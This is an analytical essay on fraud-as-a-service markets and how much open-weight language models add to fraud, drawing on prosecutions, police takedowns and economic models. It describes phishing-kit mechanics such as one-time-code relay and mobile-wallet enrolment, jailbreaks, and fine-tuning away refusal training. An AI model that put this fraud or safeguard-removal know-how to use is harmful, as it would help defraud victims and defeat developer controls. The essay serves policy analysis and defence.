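# Fraud-as-a-service markets and the marginal uplift from open-weight AI models

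## Fraud services, open-weight models and the idea of uplift

In fraud-as-a-service, specialists sell or rent parts of a fraud to other criminals. These parts include software, stolen data, the labour of people who talk to victims, and money laundering. The trade predates today's AI. The British government's current plan against fraud, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), treats it as routine and says that subscriptions lower the barriers to entry, cut costs and make sophisticated methods available to "anyone willing to pay".

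Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. The better ones can write fluent messages and hold a conversation, which is a large part of a fraudster's work, so there is reason to worry about releasing them. How much harm a release adds depends on the resources fraudsters already had, which were considerable.

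### A fake bank call and its suppliers

Between June 2021 and December 2023, a small group working from a flat in Dartford, Kent, called more than 1,000 people across Britain, pretending to be their banks. The callers told victims that fraudulent transactions had compromised their accounts, then persuaded them to pay a third party or give up access to the accounts. Victims lost up to £277,000. ROCU, the network of regional police units that deals with organised crime, described the case in July 2026, after a court jailed the organiser for three years and nine months.

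A fraud like this one has four stages, and the criminal can have others do almost all of the work. The stages are reaching the victim (contact), getting them to believe a story (deception), using the story to obtain a payment, password or card details (collection), and turning the proceeds into money the criminal can safely spend (cash-out).

To contact victims, the Dartford organiser used iSpoof, a website that sold caller-ID spoofing, which made calls appear to come from a bank or another trusted number. Customers paid by the month and also got tools for extracting passwords and PINs, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023). Police largely dismantled iSpoof in 2022, but a competitor, Russian Coms, was already in business. It charged £350 a month, or £1,000 for three months, for a web-based phone with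 unlimited minutes, round-the-clock support, hold music and a voice changer that supposedly matched the caller's accent to the victim's location, according to Computer Weekly's *Police hunt scammers after takedown of Russian Coms fraud platform* (2024). An earlier version came as a handset and cost £1,200 to £1,400 for six months. In July 2026, Britain's National Crime Agency (2026) announced charges against five people over Russian Coms.

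Deception is the stage that seems best suited to a language model, but in the Dartford case people did it. The organiser employed several women as callers, and police judged one of them the most significant and probably the most successful. Elsewhere, software was already doing some of this work. From September 2019 to March 2021, three young men in England ran OTP.Agency, a service for tricking people out of one-time passcodes, the short codes that confirm a login. Computer Weekly's *Three sentenced over OTP.Agency MFA fraud service* describes a basic plan at £30 a week, which included a bot that made the fake calls, and a top plan at £380 a month, which added a text-to-speech tool and call scripts the operators had written. One of the three handled technical support. All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

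Fraudsters sometimes collect a victim's details before calling. A phishing kit is a ready-made package of fake web pages and tools that collects victims' credentials. LabHost, which police took down in April 2024, charged a monthly fee for access to such pages, which imitated banks, government bodies and businesses. The CPS's *Man who created 'one-stop shop for phishing' jailed* (2025) explains that subscribers could sell the details or use them to persuade the victim to make a transfer. The site's operator also gave subscribers technical advice over encrypted chat.

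The remaining step is cash-out. When a victim pays a "third party", the recipient is often a money mule, a person or account that receives stolen money and passes it on. Many mules do not know the money is stolen. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) describes job advertisements for a "transaction processor" working from home. The recruit keeps a commission, forwards the rest by irreversible transfer, and is personally liable for the money once the fraud is discovered. Even the man behind LabHost had someone else convert the $230,000 he earned in cryptocurrency into cash.

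### From home-made tools to subscriptions

Before about 2004, according to Moore and colleagues, the typical card fraudster carried out every step himself. He bought a machine for encoding cards, got a job in a shop where he could copy customers' cards, and went out at night to empty cash machines. Then online black markets appeared, in which one person stole card numbers, a broker bought them and a specialist cashier got the money out. Moore and colleagues compare the gain in productivity to Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker performs one step in making a pin.

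Hacking took a similar path, which ended in subscriptions, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). In the 1980s a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. In the 1990s a larger group of novices began using tools that others had made, often without understanding them. Later a market developed for tools that were hard to use, along with a side trade in helping buyers set them up. Eventually sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for access, with help included, than to sell them.

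This allowed a much wider range of people to take part. Someone who buys a tool still has to learn it, but someone who rents the result needs "no technical skill whatsoever", according to *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues. The provider supplies the skill and does a great deal of dull work, such as advertising, keeping servers running, answering complaints and laundering the takings.

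iSpoof's operators made about £3.2 million from subscriptions, while its users' victims lost at least £100 million, so the operators received at most about three pence for every pound lost. They must have rented out the tool partly because they couldn't have taken the rest of the money themselves. Someone who can run a spoofing website can't necessarily spend all day persuading strangers on the phone, or find people to receive the money.

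*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) makes the same point with spam. An early spammer had to send the mail, acquire the address lists, build the shop, store the goods, take the payments and deal with the customers. Later, a dozen separate parties might share that work. In the paper's example, a spammer sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys accounts from people who register them in bulk, and they pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs and other specialists to pass the text-message checks. He gets hosting, card processing and the handbags from other suppliers. Each supplier serves many customers, which spreads its costs. A subscriber pays whether or not his frauds succeed, so he bears that commercial risk instead of the seller. The seller still carries legal risk. iSpoof's main administrator was sentenced to 13 years and four months,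 more than three times the sentence of the Dartford organiser who used it.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued that the stolen goods sold openly in the early chat-room markets were easy to get and hard to turn into cash, which would explain why someone would sell a $2,000 asset for 50 cents. Cashiers' services were among the most sought after there. On their account, cheats were also so common that serious criminals avoided the open channels and dealt repeatedly with partners they trusted. A monthly subscription with a support desk seems to be one way to get repeat dealing without a gang, though it doesn't make every stage of a fraud easy to buy. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) accept that outsourcing lowers the barriers for newcomers, but they point out that researchers had specific examples of it and understood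 the overall picture much less well.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model's weights are a long list of numbers, adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the weights, a strong enough computer and standard software can run the model, and a criminal can ignore any restrictions in its licence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and the licence forbids some uses.

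When a company keeps a model on its own servers, customers send requests through an account and the company returns the model's answers. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. Of these safeguards, only refusal training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusal training but not the company's filters or account monitoring.

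Refusal training doesn't hold up well after release either. Extra training gives a model its tendency to refuse, and a user who has the weights can remove that tendency by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The maker of the resulting uncensored model can share it, so the work needs doing only once. Kapoor and colleagues add that customers can sometimes do much the same to a closed model if the company sells fine-tuning as a service, but only within the limits the company sets.

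Release is also permanent. A developer can withdraw the file and ask the sites that distribute it to do the same, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share their copies. Monitoring is hard because, by default, the developer cannot see what a downloaded model does, whether it runs on the user's own computer or on a rented cloud machine. Firms that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers run, so Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with them, but a fraudster could avoid this by running the model elsewhere.

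A closed model is still not secure. Kapoor and colleagues say only that its developer can restrict or block access "in theory". Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. Thomas and colleagues also found fraudulent accounts for sale on underground forums, so a fraudster whose account the company closes can presumably come back under another name. With a closed model, he faces some inconvenience and may lose access at a bad moment, whereas an open model requires him to pay for hardware and either have the skill to set it up or find someone who does.

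### Uplift and baseline

Marginal uplift is the extra success, scale or saving that a criminal gets from a model, compared with what was available without it (the baseline). Much of the disagreement over open models is about the baseline.

In an invented example, two people want to steal card details with a fake delivery-company page. The newcomer has no phishing kit and can't build a web page. The kit owner has paid $200 for a kit that includes the pages, the messages and technical support. Without an AI model, the newcomer collects no cards in a month and the kit owner collects 50. With the same open-weight model, the newcomer puts together a passable scam and collects 40 cards in a month, while the kit owner polishes the messages and collects 55. The model's uplift is 40 cards for the newcomer and 5 for the kit owner.

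An experiment comparing novices who had the model with novices who had nothing would correctly find an uplift of 40 cards for those novices. But the newcomer could have bought the kit, and compared with that, the model saved him $200 but got him ten fewer cards, which is hardly uplift. The kit may be worth less than its price, since Herley and Florêncio cite kits with hidden code that sent the stolen details back to the kit's author. Policy analysts disagree about which baseline to use. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology such as web search, and rented fraud tools seem to count as existing technology too.

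So does an existing service market make a new open model matter less, or more?

The kit owner's case suggests less uplift. If scripts, fake pages and automated calls are already for sale, a model mostly replaces a cheap purchase. Hughes and colleagues, who searched a very large archive of underground forum and chat posts, lean towards this view. They found that AI was bringing an intensification of the existing trade in services "rather than a rupture", and that novices got little from AI coding tools that they couldn't get from ready-made scripts.

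The argument for greater uplift starts from the same market. A language model can't supply a bank account to receive stolen money, and a newcomer who had to arrange one alone would get nowhere with a well-written message. Because he can rent everything else, the message may be the only thing he was missing. Williams argues a strong version of this view in *Acting in Self-Defense*, a 2025 opinion piece ("AI hasn't invented new crime; it has franchised it"), but relies on alarming cases and makes no comparison with a baseline.

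Sellers can also build a model into a service once, for all their customers. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes EvilTokens, which Microsoft took offline in September 2026, as a do-it-yourself phishing kit aimed at Outlook email accounts. It cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and its AI tools searched the inboxes that subscribers had broken into for the best way to make money from them (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). British police arrested two men and released them on bail. A developer can at least try to cut off a seller like this from a closed model, but not from one with open weights.

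Which effect is larger probably depends on the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole fraud. A model that can talk will bring more money to a gang that is short of callers. If the gang is short of mules instead, the model will bring it more victims who are ready to pay, but the gang will lack the accounts to receive their money.

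## Economic theory: how a market for services changes the value of a new tool

Simple arithmetic can show when a service market reduces or increases the uplift from a language model. The worked examples use invented fraudsters and prices, except where a price is attributed to a named author.

### Saving against the market

Take one stage of a fraud, such as making a fake bank page and the messages that lead people to it. A criminal can do this himself at a cost of h, most of it his own time, or rent it at a price of s. With a language model the stage costs him m. Before the model existed he would have taken the cheaper of the other two options, so the model saves him

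max(0, min(h, s) − m).

The zero is there because a criminal who finds the model dearer than what he already uses will ignore it.

Suppose doing the job unaided costs $2,000 (h), renting a service costs $200 (s) and using the model costs $50 (m). The model saves $1,950 compared with doing the job unaided, but only $150 compared with renting. For anyone who knows where to rent, the $1,950 figure is thirteen times the actual saving. Even a free model would save a renter only $200.

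The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the kit and the model do the job equally well. A kit comes with fixed messages, whereas a model can answer a doubtful victim within seconds, perhaps in a language the kit's author doesn't speak. That advantage brings in extra victims, which the formula leaves out because it counts only the criminal's costs. A saving of $150 takes no money from anyone else unless he spends it on reaching more people.

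### The stage that runs out first

Extra victims are worth something to a gang only if it can collect their money. The number it can collect from is

min(conversations × conversion rate, cash-out capacity),

where the conversion rate is the share of conversations that end with someone ready to pay, and cash-out capacity is the number of victims whose payments the gang's mules can handle.

A hypothetical gang holds 1,000 conversations a month, and 0.5% of them succeed, which gives five victims. Its money mules could handle payments from eight. Each victim pays $4,000 and the launderers keep 30%, so the gang makes $14,000. Then it starts using a language model and triples its conversations. Now 15 people are ready to pay, but the mules can still handle only eight, so conversations beyond the first 1,600 add no income. The gang makes $22,400, or 1.6 times its original income. If it can recruit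 enough mules by raising the fee to 40% on all payments, it makes $36,000, or 2.6 times its original income.

| Situation | Conversations | Ready to pay | Cashed out | Laundering fee | Gang's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 30% | $14,000 |
| Model, same mules | 3,000 | 15 | 8 | 30% | $22,400 |
| Model, more mules for hire | 3,000 | 15 | 15 | 40% | $36,000 |
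| Model, no mules at all | 3,000 | 15 | 0 | n/a | $0 |

The same language model adds $8,400 a month for a gang that can't find more money mules, $22,000 for one that can, and nothing for a newcomer who has no way of receiving money. So a service market reduces the model's uplift when it sells a substitute for the model, and increases that uplift when it eases a bottleneck that the model can't.

The gang's income doesn't measure the harm. Between the first row and the third, victims' losses triple, from $20,000 to $60,000, and the launderers' share quadruples, from $6,000 to $24,000. When one stage is scarce, the people who control it get much of the benefit of an improvement at another stage.

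A gang that has reached its cash-out limit can still use a model to cut costs. In romance-baiting, fraudsters cultivate an online relationship before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that about 87% of the workforce in these scams handles the early conversations, which are scripted, repetitive and conducted in text. Replacing those workers with a model would save a great deal in wages and food without necessarily increasing the number of victims. In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, insiders reported models handling the opening messages, but none reported a model running a whole scam.

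Some evidence suggests that writing wasn't the scarce stage in phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in attacks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found none. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. If losing free domain names cut phishing sharply while gaining a free writing tool didn't increase it, domain names were probably the bottleneck. But counts of reported attacks are rough, and these date from when models were far weaker than they are now. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models.

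The bottleneck formula has two faults, one that overstates the value of extra conversations and one that understates it. First, it gives the extra 2,000 conversations the same conversion rate as the first 1,000, although a sensible gang would have started with its best prospects. If the extra ones succeed half as often, the gang ends up with ten willing victims instead of 15, and hiring more mules at 40% brings in $24,000, only slightly more than the $22,400 it could make with its existing ones. Second, the formula counts victims but ignores how rich they are. A gang with 15 willing victims and room for eight will pick the eight with the most money. If those are worth $6,000 each, it makes $33,600 without hiring anybody, as long as the mules' accounts can take the larger payments.

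### One skilled seller

Both formulas describe a single criminal or gang and leave out how most criminals get their tools. Suppose that a researcher gives 100 novices an open-weight model and a week to build an assistant that can run a scam conversation, and that two of them manage it. The researcher could fairly report that the model helps 2% of novices. Meanwhile, one competent programmer spends a month building the same kind of assistant and rents it to 500 customers. If it adds $1,000 a month to each customer's takings, the total uplift is $500,000 a month. Nearly all of the customers would have failed the researcher's test, but this does not reduce the uplift, because only one person has to be able to build the assistant.

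Hughes and colleagues name the two ends of this range. In Vibercrime, the low end, chatbots that write code make it a little easier for individuals to get started but leave the economics of cybercrime unchanged. In the Stand-Alone Complex, the high end, someone packages most of a criminal gang's work into software that one person can run. They found the underground much closer to the low end, but their account of how cybercriminals innovate still gives a reason to watch the sellers. They argue that the underground rarely invents new technology, because it lacks the research money and skills, but that it is good at adapting other people's mature technology, and that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made parts.

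Multiplying one customer's uplift by 500 will usually overstate the total. The customers compete for the same mules, which raises the laundering fee for all of them, and some of them will be talking to the same victims. A seller also has to advertise, so he is easier to find than 500 people working quietly on their own computers. When police arrest him, every customer loses the service on the same day. If the assistant uses open weights, though, a successor can start again with the same model.

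An AI model could also shrink the market for fraud services. Gangs rent these services partly because they lack skills, and a gang that can use a model to write its own scam pages and solve its own technical problems may stop paying a specialist. Fewer outsiders could then cheat it or inform on it. If gangs did this, tests of how much a model helps people working without a vendor would be less misleading than they are today.

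### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

Each conversation takes effort and most lead nowhere, so a gang can't simply increase their number, as the arithmetic so far assumes. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why emails offering a share of a vast fortune in return for an advance payment so often mention Nigeria. The country was already a byword for this fraud, and scammers could have claimed to be writing from somewhere else, such as Switzerland. Yet of the emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

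Herley's answer is that a ridiculous email works as a filter. Sending it costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs hours of correspondence, and most of them will eventually realise what is going on or refuse to pay. In statistical terms, these people are the scammer's false positives. A ridiculous email drives them away before he spends time on them, and the few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

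He writes C for the cost of pursuing one person, G for the net gain from a person who pays, and d for the density of victims, meaning the share of people pursued who would pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable when

d > C / (G + C).

G is what remains after the cost C, so G + C is the amount the victim sends. Suppose that amount is $2,000. If each conversation costs $20, a figure Herley uses as an illustration, following up is profitable when more than 1% of the people who reply will send money. If a language model holds the conversation for $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.025%, or one person in 4,000.

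A lower cost per reply changes which email is best. Suppose a ridiculous email brings 100 replies, five of them from people who will pay, and a plausible one brings 5,000 replies, 15 of them from people who will pay. Each victim pays $2,000, and laundering fees are left out because they don't affect the comparison much. With human correspondents at $20 a reply, the ridiculous email makes $8,000 and the plausible one loses $70,000. At $0.50 a reply, the ridiculous email makes $9,950 and the plausible one makes $27,500, so the scammer should drop the Nigeria story, and he will have three times as many victims. If he can cash out only five victims, however, he should keep the ridiculous email, because the plausible one would require nearly 1,700 conversations to find five people who will pay.

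Fifty cents may be too high. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten commercial and open models play the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the item is free but the buyer must pay for delivery in advance. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, and about 2.5 cents for every conversation in which the buyer paid. With a delivery fee of $70, nearly 29% of buyers would have to fall for the fraud to cover labour at $20 a conversation, but only about one in 4,700 at 1.5 cents. Frauds that were too small to be worth a person's time become worth running, which is probably the largest change that cheap conversation makes to Herley's argument. But the buyers were simulated, with the same model playing both parts, so the conversion rates are weak evidence about real people, and Squire left out the work of creating marketplace and payment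 accounts.

Herley also considered an attacker who can rank people by how promising they look and pursue only the best prospects. In one of his examples, the gain from a victim is nine times the cost of pursuing someone, one person in 100 is a potential victim, and the attacker can tell which of two people is the potential victim 90% of the time. The attacker's best strategy is to pursue 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of everybody else, because pursuing more would waste too much effort on people who won't pay. If the cost of conversation falls to one-eleventh and nothing else changes, the best strategy is to pursue about 82% of the potential victims and 18% of everybody else. The attacker then finds 2.4 times as many victims by pursuing almost 12 times as many people.

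One reason to be cautious about the theory is that Herley has no data on how often either kind of email succeeds. His only evidence is that scammers behave as if he were right, and they might equally be copying a text already in circulation. Another is that flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* quotes a report on Ottenheimer, who analysed the language of these emails and found that the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. That fits badly with Herley's description of them as "the most gullible". His arithmetic still holds, since it only needs the email to separate people who will pay from people who will back out, but if the filter selects trusting professionals rather than gullible people, it would be harder to predict who gets through.

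Lukošiūtė and Swanda use Herley's argument to question experiments on how convincing a model's phishing emails are. They say that if scammers want a suspicious email, researchers should perhaps test whether models can write emails that are suspicious in the right way. This is a good point about frauds in which a person answers the replies. When a model answers them, filtering out skeptical recipients matters much less, and the scammer again wants a convincing email.

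Herley's theory also suggested planting false victims as a defence, because they make real ones harder to find. In his calculations, for an attacker whose gain is 20 times his cost, making victims ten times rarer cuts the number he can profitably reach by a factor of 45 if they start at one in 100, and by a factor of 3,500 if they start at one in 100,000. False victims do less damage now that a wasted conversation costs cents, but defenders can run models too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers using AI agents to play the victim, and points out that scammers give the details of their mule accounts only late in a conversation, after building trust and asking for money. A volunteer might need days to get that far. An agent can do it in many conversations at once and collect account numbers, which banks can block. The invented gang would lose far more money from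 blocked mule accounts than from wasted conversations.

### Cheats and the real price of a service

The saving formula assumed that a kit with a rental price of $200 really costs $200. Herley and Florêncio's explanation of the chat-room trade gives a reason to doubt that. They borrowed it from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1970 paper on used cars showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't.

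Suppose goods vary evenly in quality, from those a seller would give away to those he would sell only for a high price, and buyers value each item at one and a half times its seller's minimum. If the going price is $100, only sellers who value their goods at $100 or less will offer them. The average item is then worth $50 to its seller and $75 to a buyer, so nobody pays $100. If the price falls to $75, sellers of the better goods leave, and the average item is worth only about $56 to a buyer. The price keeps falling until no trade takes place, even though each item has a price that would suit both sides.

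Stolen goods fit this theory better than cars do. A seller can sell the same card number to ten people, who then race to use it. His only proof that an account holds $21,000 is a screenshot, which anyone can alter. If a buyer changes the account's password to keep rivals out, the real owner gets an email. When buyers denounce a cheat, or "ripper", he comes back under another name.

Herley and Florêncio treat the cheating as a tax on every purchase and estimate its rate. If a genuine stolen card number yields $35 on average after banks block most of the fraud, and buyers who pay $3.50 for a number must double their money on average to justify the risk, then 80% of the cards on offer must be worthless. Out of 1,000 sales, honest sellers would get $700 and cheats $2,800. The 80% depends on an assumption about the profit buyers require, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

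If the same rate applied to phishing kits, a newcomer would buy five $200 kits on average to get one that worked, for a total of $1,000. A language model would then save $950 instead of $150. An open-weight model comes free from a known developer, and its user can test it before relying on it, so cheating in the service market restores much of the uplift that low prices removed. Newcomers gain the most, because established criminals already have suppliers they trust. A criminal AI service bought from a stranger carries the same risk of cheating as the kits.

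Open crime markets didn't collapse, however. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, calls it a striking paradox that cybercriminals built an industry on such a scale amid intense distrust. Part of the explanation must be that buyers and sellers found substitutes for trust, such as monthly subscriptions and marketplaces that hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The studies that Herley and Florêncio relied on also recorded advertisements but observed no completed sales, so it is hard to tell how many buyers paid this tax. The real price of a subscription with a good reputation is probably close to the advertised one, in which case the $150 is about right.

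### Six steps and a ceiling

A fraud that is profitable for one gang may not grow into an industry. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) compare cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups and propose six factors that determine whether a new crime takes off. For a fraud in which a language model talks to the victims, the factors are as follows.

1. Preconditions: the infrastructure that the crime needs before anyone can try it, such as a capable model that criminals can get hold of.
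2. Barriers to entry, such as the skill to set the model up or the money to pay somebody who can.
3. Paths to scale, or ways to get from one successful fraud to thousands. Renting out the finished assistant is one.
4. Bottlenecks, which slow this growth. Cash-out is the obvious candidate.
5. Weak defenders, whether because nobody is responsible for stopping the crime or because those who are responsible can't.
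6. Saturation, where rivals compete for the same victims or supplies until growth stops.

An open-weight release supplies a precondition for fraud, lowers a barrier and removes one of the defenders, since the developer can no longer close a fraudster's account. It does little to relieve the bottleneck.

It also eases a shortage of money, which matters more to criminals than to other founders because they can't raise venture capital. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, one of the paper's team wrote that cybercriminals try to run a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". In Herley's example, a scammer has $10,000, each attempt costs $20, and one in 1,000 succeeds. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim, and he can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has a bad idea. At $0.50 an attempt, the same money buys 20,000 attempts, which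 would find about 20 victims, so someone who could never have afforded to learn the trade now can.

The six steps are a checklist built from case studies, which doesn't show how much each step matters. If we knew only that a model lowers barriers and leaves a bottleneck in place, we couldn't tell whether to expect 10% more fraud or ten times as much. But Herley's threshold allows a rough calculation for the last step, saturation.

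Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million, or 0.1%, would hand over $2,000 if told the right story. If each conversation costs $20, gangs break even only when 1% of the people they approach would pay, so without a good filter they can't profit and all 1,000 are safe. At $0.50, the break-even share is 0.025%, so gangs will keep talking to people until only about 250 potential victims remain and 750 have lost money. After that, another conversation costs more than it brings in, whoever holds it and however good the model is. Cheaper conversations raise this limit on the number of victims but don't remove it. At five cents, only about 25 potential victims would remain.

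Competition can make fraud unprofitable for criminals well before it stops harming everyone else. In earlier work summarised in the same paper, Herley and Florêncio compared phishing to an overgrazed common pasture and put direct losses in the United States at around $60 million a year, while the research firm Gartner estimated $3.2 billion for 2007. Yet phishers who earn almost nothing still send their emails. One spam campaign that researchers tracked from the inside sent 350 million messages and made $2,731.88 in sales, while other people paid for filters and storage and spent time deleting the messages. A glut of scams run by AI models might likewise earn each gang little while producing many more unwanted conversations.

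The ceiling's main weakness is that it also assumes a fixed supply of victims. New victims appear as people come into money, grow old or lonely, or start using new payment apps, and fraudsters change their stories when the old ones stop working. A multilingual model lets a gang approach people it couldn't talk to before. Some victims can also lose money twice. Herley notes that a person who has fallen for the Nigerian letter may be more likely to fall for the follow-up, in which someone offers to recover the lost money for a fee.

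## Market measurements: caller-ID spoofing and phishing kits

How much a language model adds to a fraud depends on what tools criminals can already rent, at what price, and how well those tools work. Spoofing services and phishing kits are unusually well documented because police seized several of their servers and prosecutors took the operators to court. Still, most of the figures come from people with a reason to prefer large ones, such as police announcing an operation, companies bringing lawsuits, or security firms selling protection. Some of the figures also contradict each other.

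### Calls from a trusted number

iSpoof, the service behind the Dartford calls, also let its customers send recorded messages, and it earned more than €3.7 million in 16 months, according to Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders. Of the £100 million or more that its users stole, £43 million came from people in Britain, and investigators believe the true total is far higher because many victims never report a fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Man Sentenced to 13 Years for Running Multi-Million Fraud Website*.

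Users of its competitor Russian Coms made 1.3 million calls to 500,000 British phone numbers over three years, and people who reported a loss lost an average of £9,400, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Platform Shut Down by UK Authorities After 1.8 Million Fraudulent Calls*. Ravikumar, reporting for Reuters, cites National Crime Agency estimates of 170,000 British victims and losses in the tens of millions of pounds.

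The average loss of £9,400 can't apply to all 170,000 people, because their losses would then total £1.6 billion. Even £90 million would cover fewer than 10,000 people at that average. Most of the 170,000 must have lost much less, or given away personal details without losing money, and the average describes only those whose loss was large enough to report. On these figures, at most about one in 50 of the phone numbers called led to a large loss.

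A single loss of £9,400 would pay for more than two years of Russian Coms at £350 a month. The subscription included unlimited minutes, yet its customers together made only about 1,200 calls a day to British numbers, so the price of the spoofed line can't have been what held them back. Rowe's *Russian Coms closed* also lists an "instant handset wipe" among the advertised features, but customers still had to do the talking. Callers' time probably limited the number of calls, though a shortage of mule accounts could also have kept it down.

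### What a phishing kit contains

LabHost had three plans, according to *LabHost takedown* by Trend Micro, a security company that helped the police investigation. For $179 a month, a customer got dozens of fake pages of Canadian institutions and could keep three running at once. The $249 plan added American institutions and raised the limit to 20, and the $300 plan had more than 70 pages for organisations in over two dozen other countries. LabHost's staff also made pages to order. The platform included a tool for sending text messages, statistics on each campaign and storage for stolen details. Customers had to rent a server, and the platform then installed the pages on it.

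The harder part is getting past the bank's one-time codes. LabHost did this with an adversary-in-the-middle tool, which relays messages between the victim and the real bank. Krebs on Security (2025) describes another method, used by Lighthouse, a kit from a group of Chinese phishing services. When a victim types in a card number, the site tries to add the card to an Apple or Google mobile wallet on a phone the fraudsters control. The bank sends the victim a genuine code, and the fake page asks for it. If the victim enters it, the fraudsters can use the phone to pay with the card. Codes expire within a few minutes, so somebody has to be at the phones. The group boasted of "300+ front desk staff worldwide".

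Outsider, another Chinese kit, cost $88 a week or $200 a month and came with more than 290 templates, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its operators could watch a victim's entries arrive, choose whether to ask for a text code, a PIN or approval in an app, and send the victim back to enter another card (Mascellino, 2026, *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*). The kit captured details even when the victim abandoned the form. Darcula, a similar service, showed its fake postal and vehicle-registry pages only to visitors whose browser identified itself as an iPhone's, according to *Bypassing Array Canaries via Autonomous Function Call Resolution* (2025).

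None of this needs a language model, and the customer base was small compared with the harm. LabHost had more than 2,000 criminal users when it closed. The CPS counts at least a million victims in 91 countries and losses of at least £100 million, or roughly £100 per victim and £50,000 per customer. Claessens (2026) reports in *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* that Kratos, which German and American authorities dismantled in July 2026, had more than 1,800 customers and fed 15,000 phishing campaigns a month. That is an average of about eight campaigns a month per customer.

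The estimates of money lost are less reliable. The FBI attributes about 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses to Outsider since July 2023. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, which announced a lawsuit against the same operation, puts the losses "in the millions". The FBI's figures work out to about $491 a card. US federal sentencing guidelines have long counted each stolen card number as a loss of at least $500, so the $1.9 billion may well be the number of cards multiplied by that minimum.

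It also works out at about $650 million a year for one kit. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) puts American users' losses to all text-message phishing in 2024 at $470 million. Outsider had victims in 55 countries, and banks absorb much card fraud before it reaches any consumer survey, so the two figures could both be right, but they can't be measuring the same thing.

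Google's *A dual strategy* attributes to Lighthouse over a million victims worldwide and between 12.7 million and 115 million stolen cards in the United States alone. A million people are unlikely to have lost even 12.7 million cards, so the range presumably includes thefts by other groups.

The prices are firmer because they come from the sellers' own terms and are consistent with each other. A complete kit costs about $200 a month. Outsider's main sales group had more than 230 buyers, which at that price would bring in about $46,000 a month. As with iSpoof, that is tiny compared with the losses. Those 230 buyers would have had to steal nearly 17,000 cards each on average to reach the FBI's count, so either a few large gangs did most of the stealing or many customers never joined the group.

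### How much of a fraud is for sale

Van Wegberg and colleagues used six years of data from eight anonymous online markets in *Plug and Prey?* to measure how far criminals could outsource each step. They found something for sale at most steps, but the choice was often narrow and sales modest. They estimated that all cybercrime goods and services on these markets brought in at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017. iSpoof alone took in about a quarter of that amount in 16 months, so part of the growth since then has probably happened on sellers' own sites and chat channels, which a study of anonymous markets doesn't cover.

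Advertisements make the kits sound more complete than they are. The Outsider operation had separate groups for writing the software, supplying target lists, sending bulk texts, turning stolen cards into money, and recruiting on Telegram. Lighthouse divided the work in nearly the same way, and Google's complaint, quoted by Krebs on Security, alleged that none of Lighthouse's schemes could make money unless the groups cooperated. A novice who pays $88 therefore gets the pages and the control panel, but still has to find targets, get the texts sent, and turn stolen cards into money. The sellers' contacts make that easier, at extra cost.

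Some of the software is also less varied than the number of sellers suggests. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, took apart 1,300 kits collected from 2020 to 2023 and found that the parts that keep a page working were very similar or identical. Reused code makes kits cheap to produce but easier to detect, because a defender who recognises one can recognise many. If a model wrote a whole kit from scratch, defenders would lose that advantage, and a criminal might value that more than saving the subscription fee.

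Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied specialisation on the buyers' side in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They collected 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on a darknet forum and sorted the communities into six stages, from hacking to laundering. Of about 50,800 accounts, 71.6% took part in only one stage, and just 89 were active in forged identities, bank fraud and laundering as well as at least one earlier stage. The researchers conclude that separate groups of specialists carry out the later stages.

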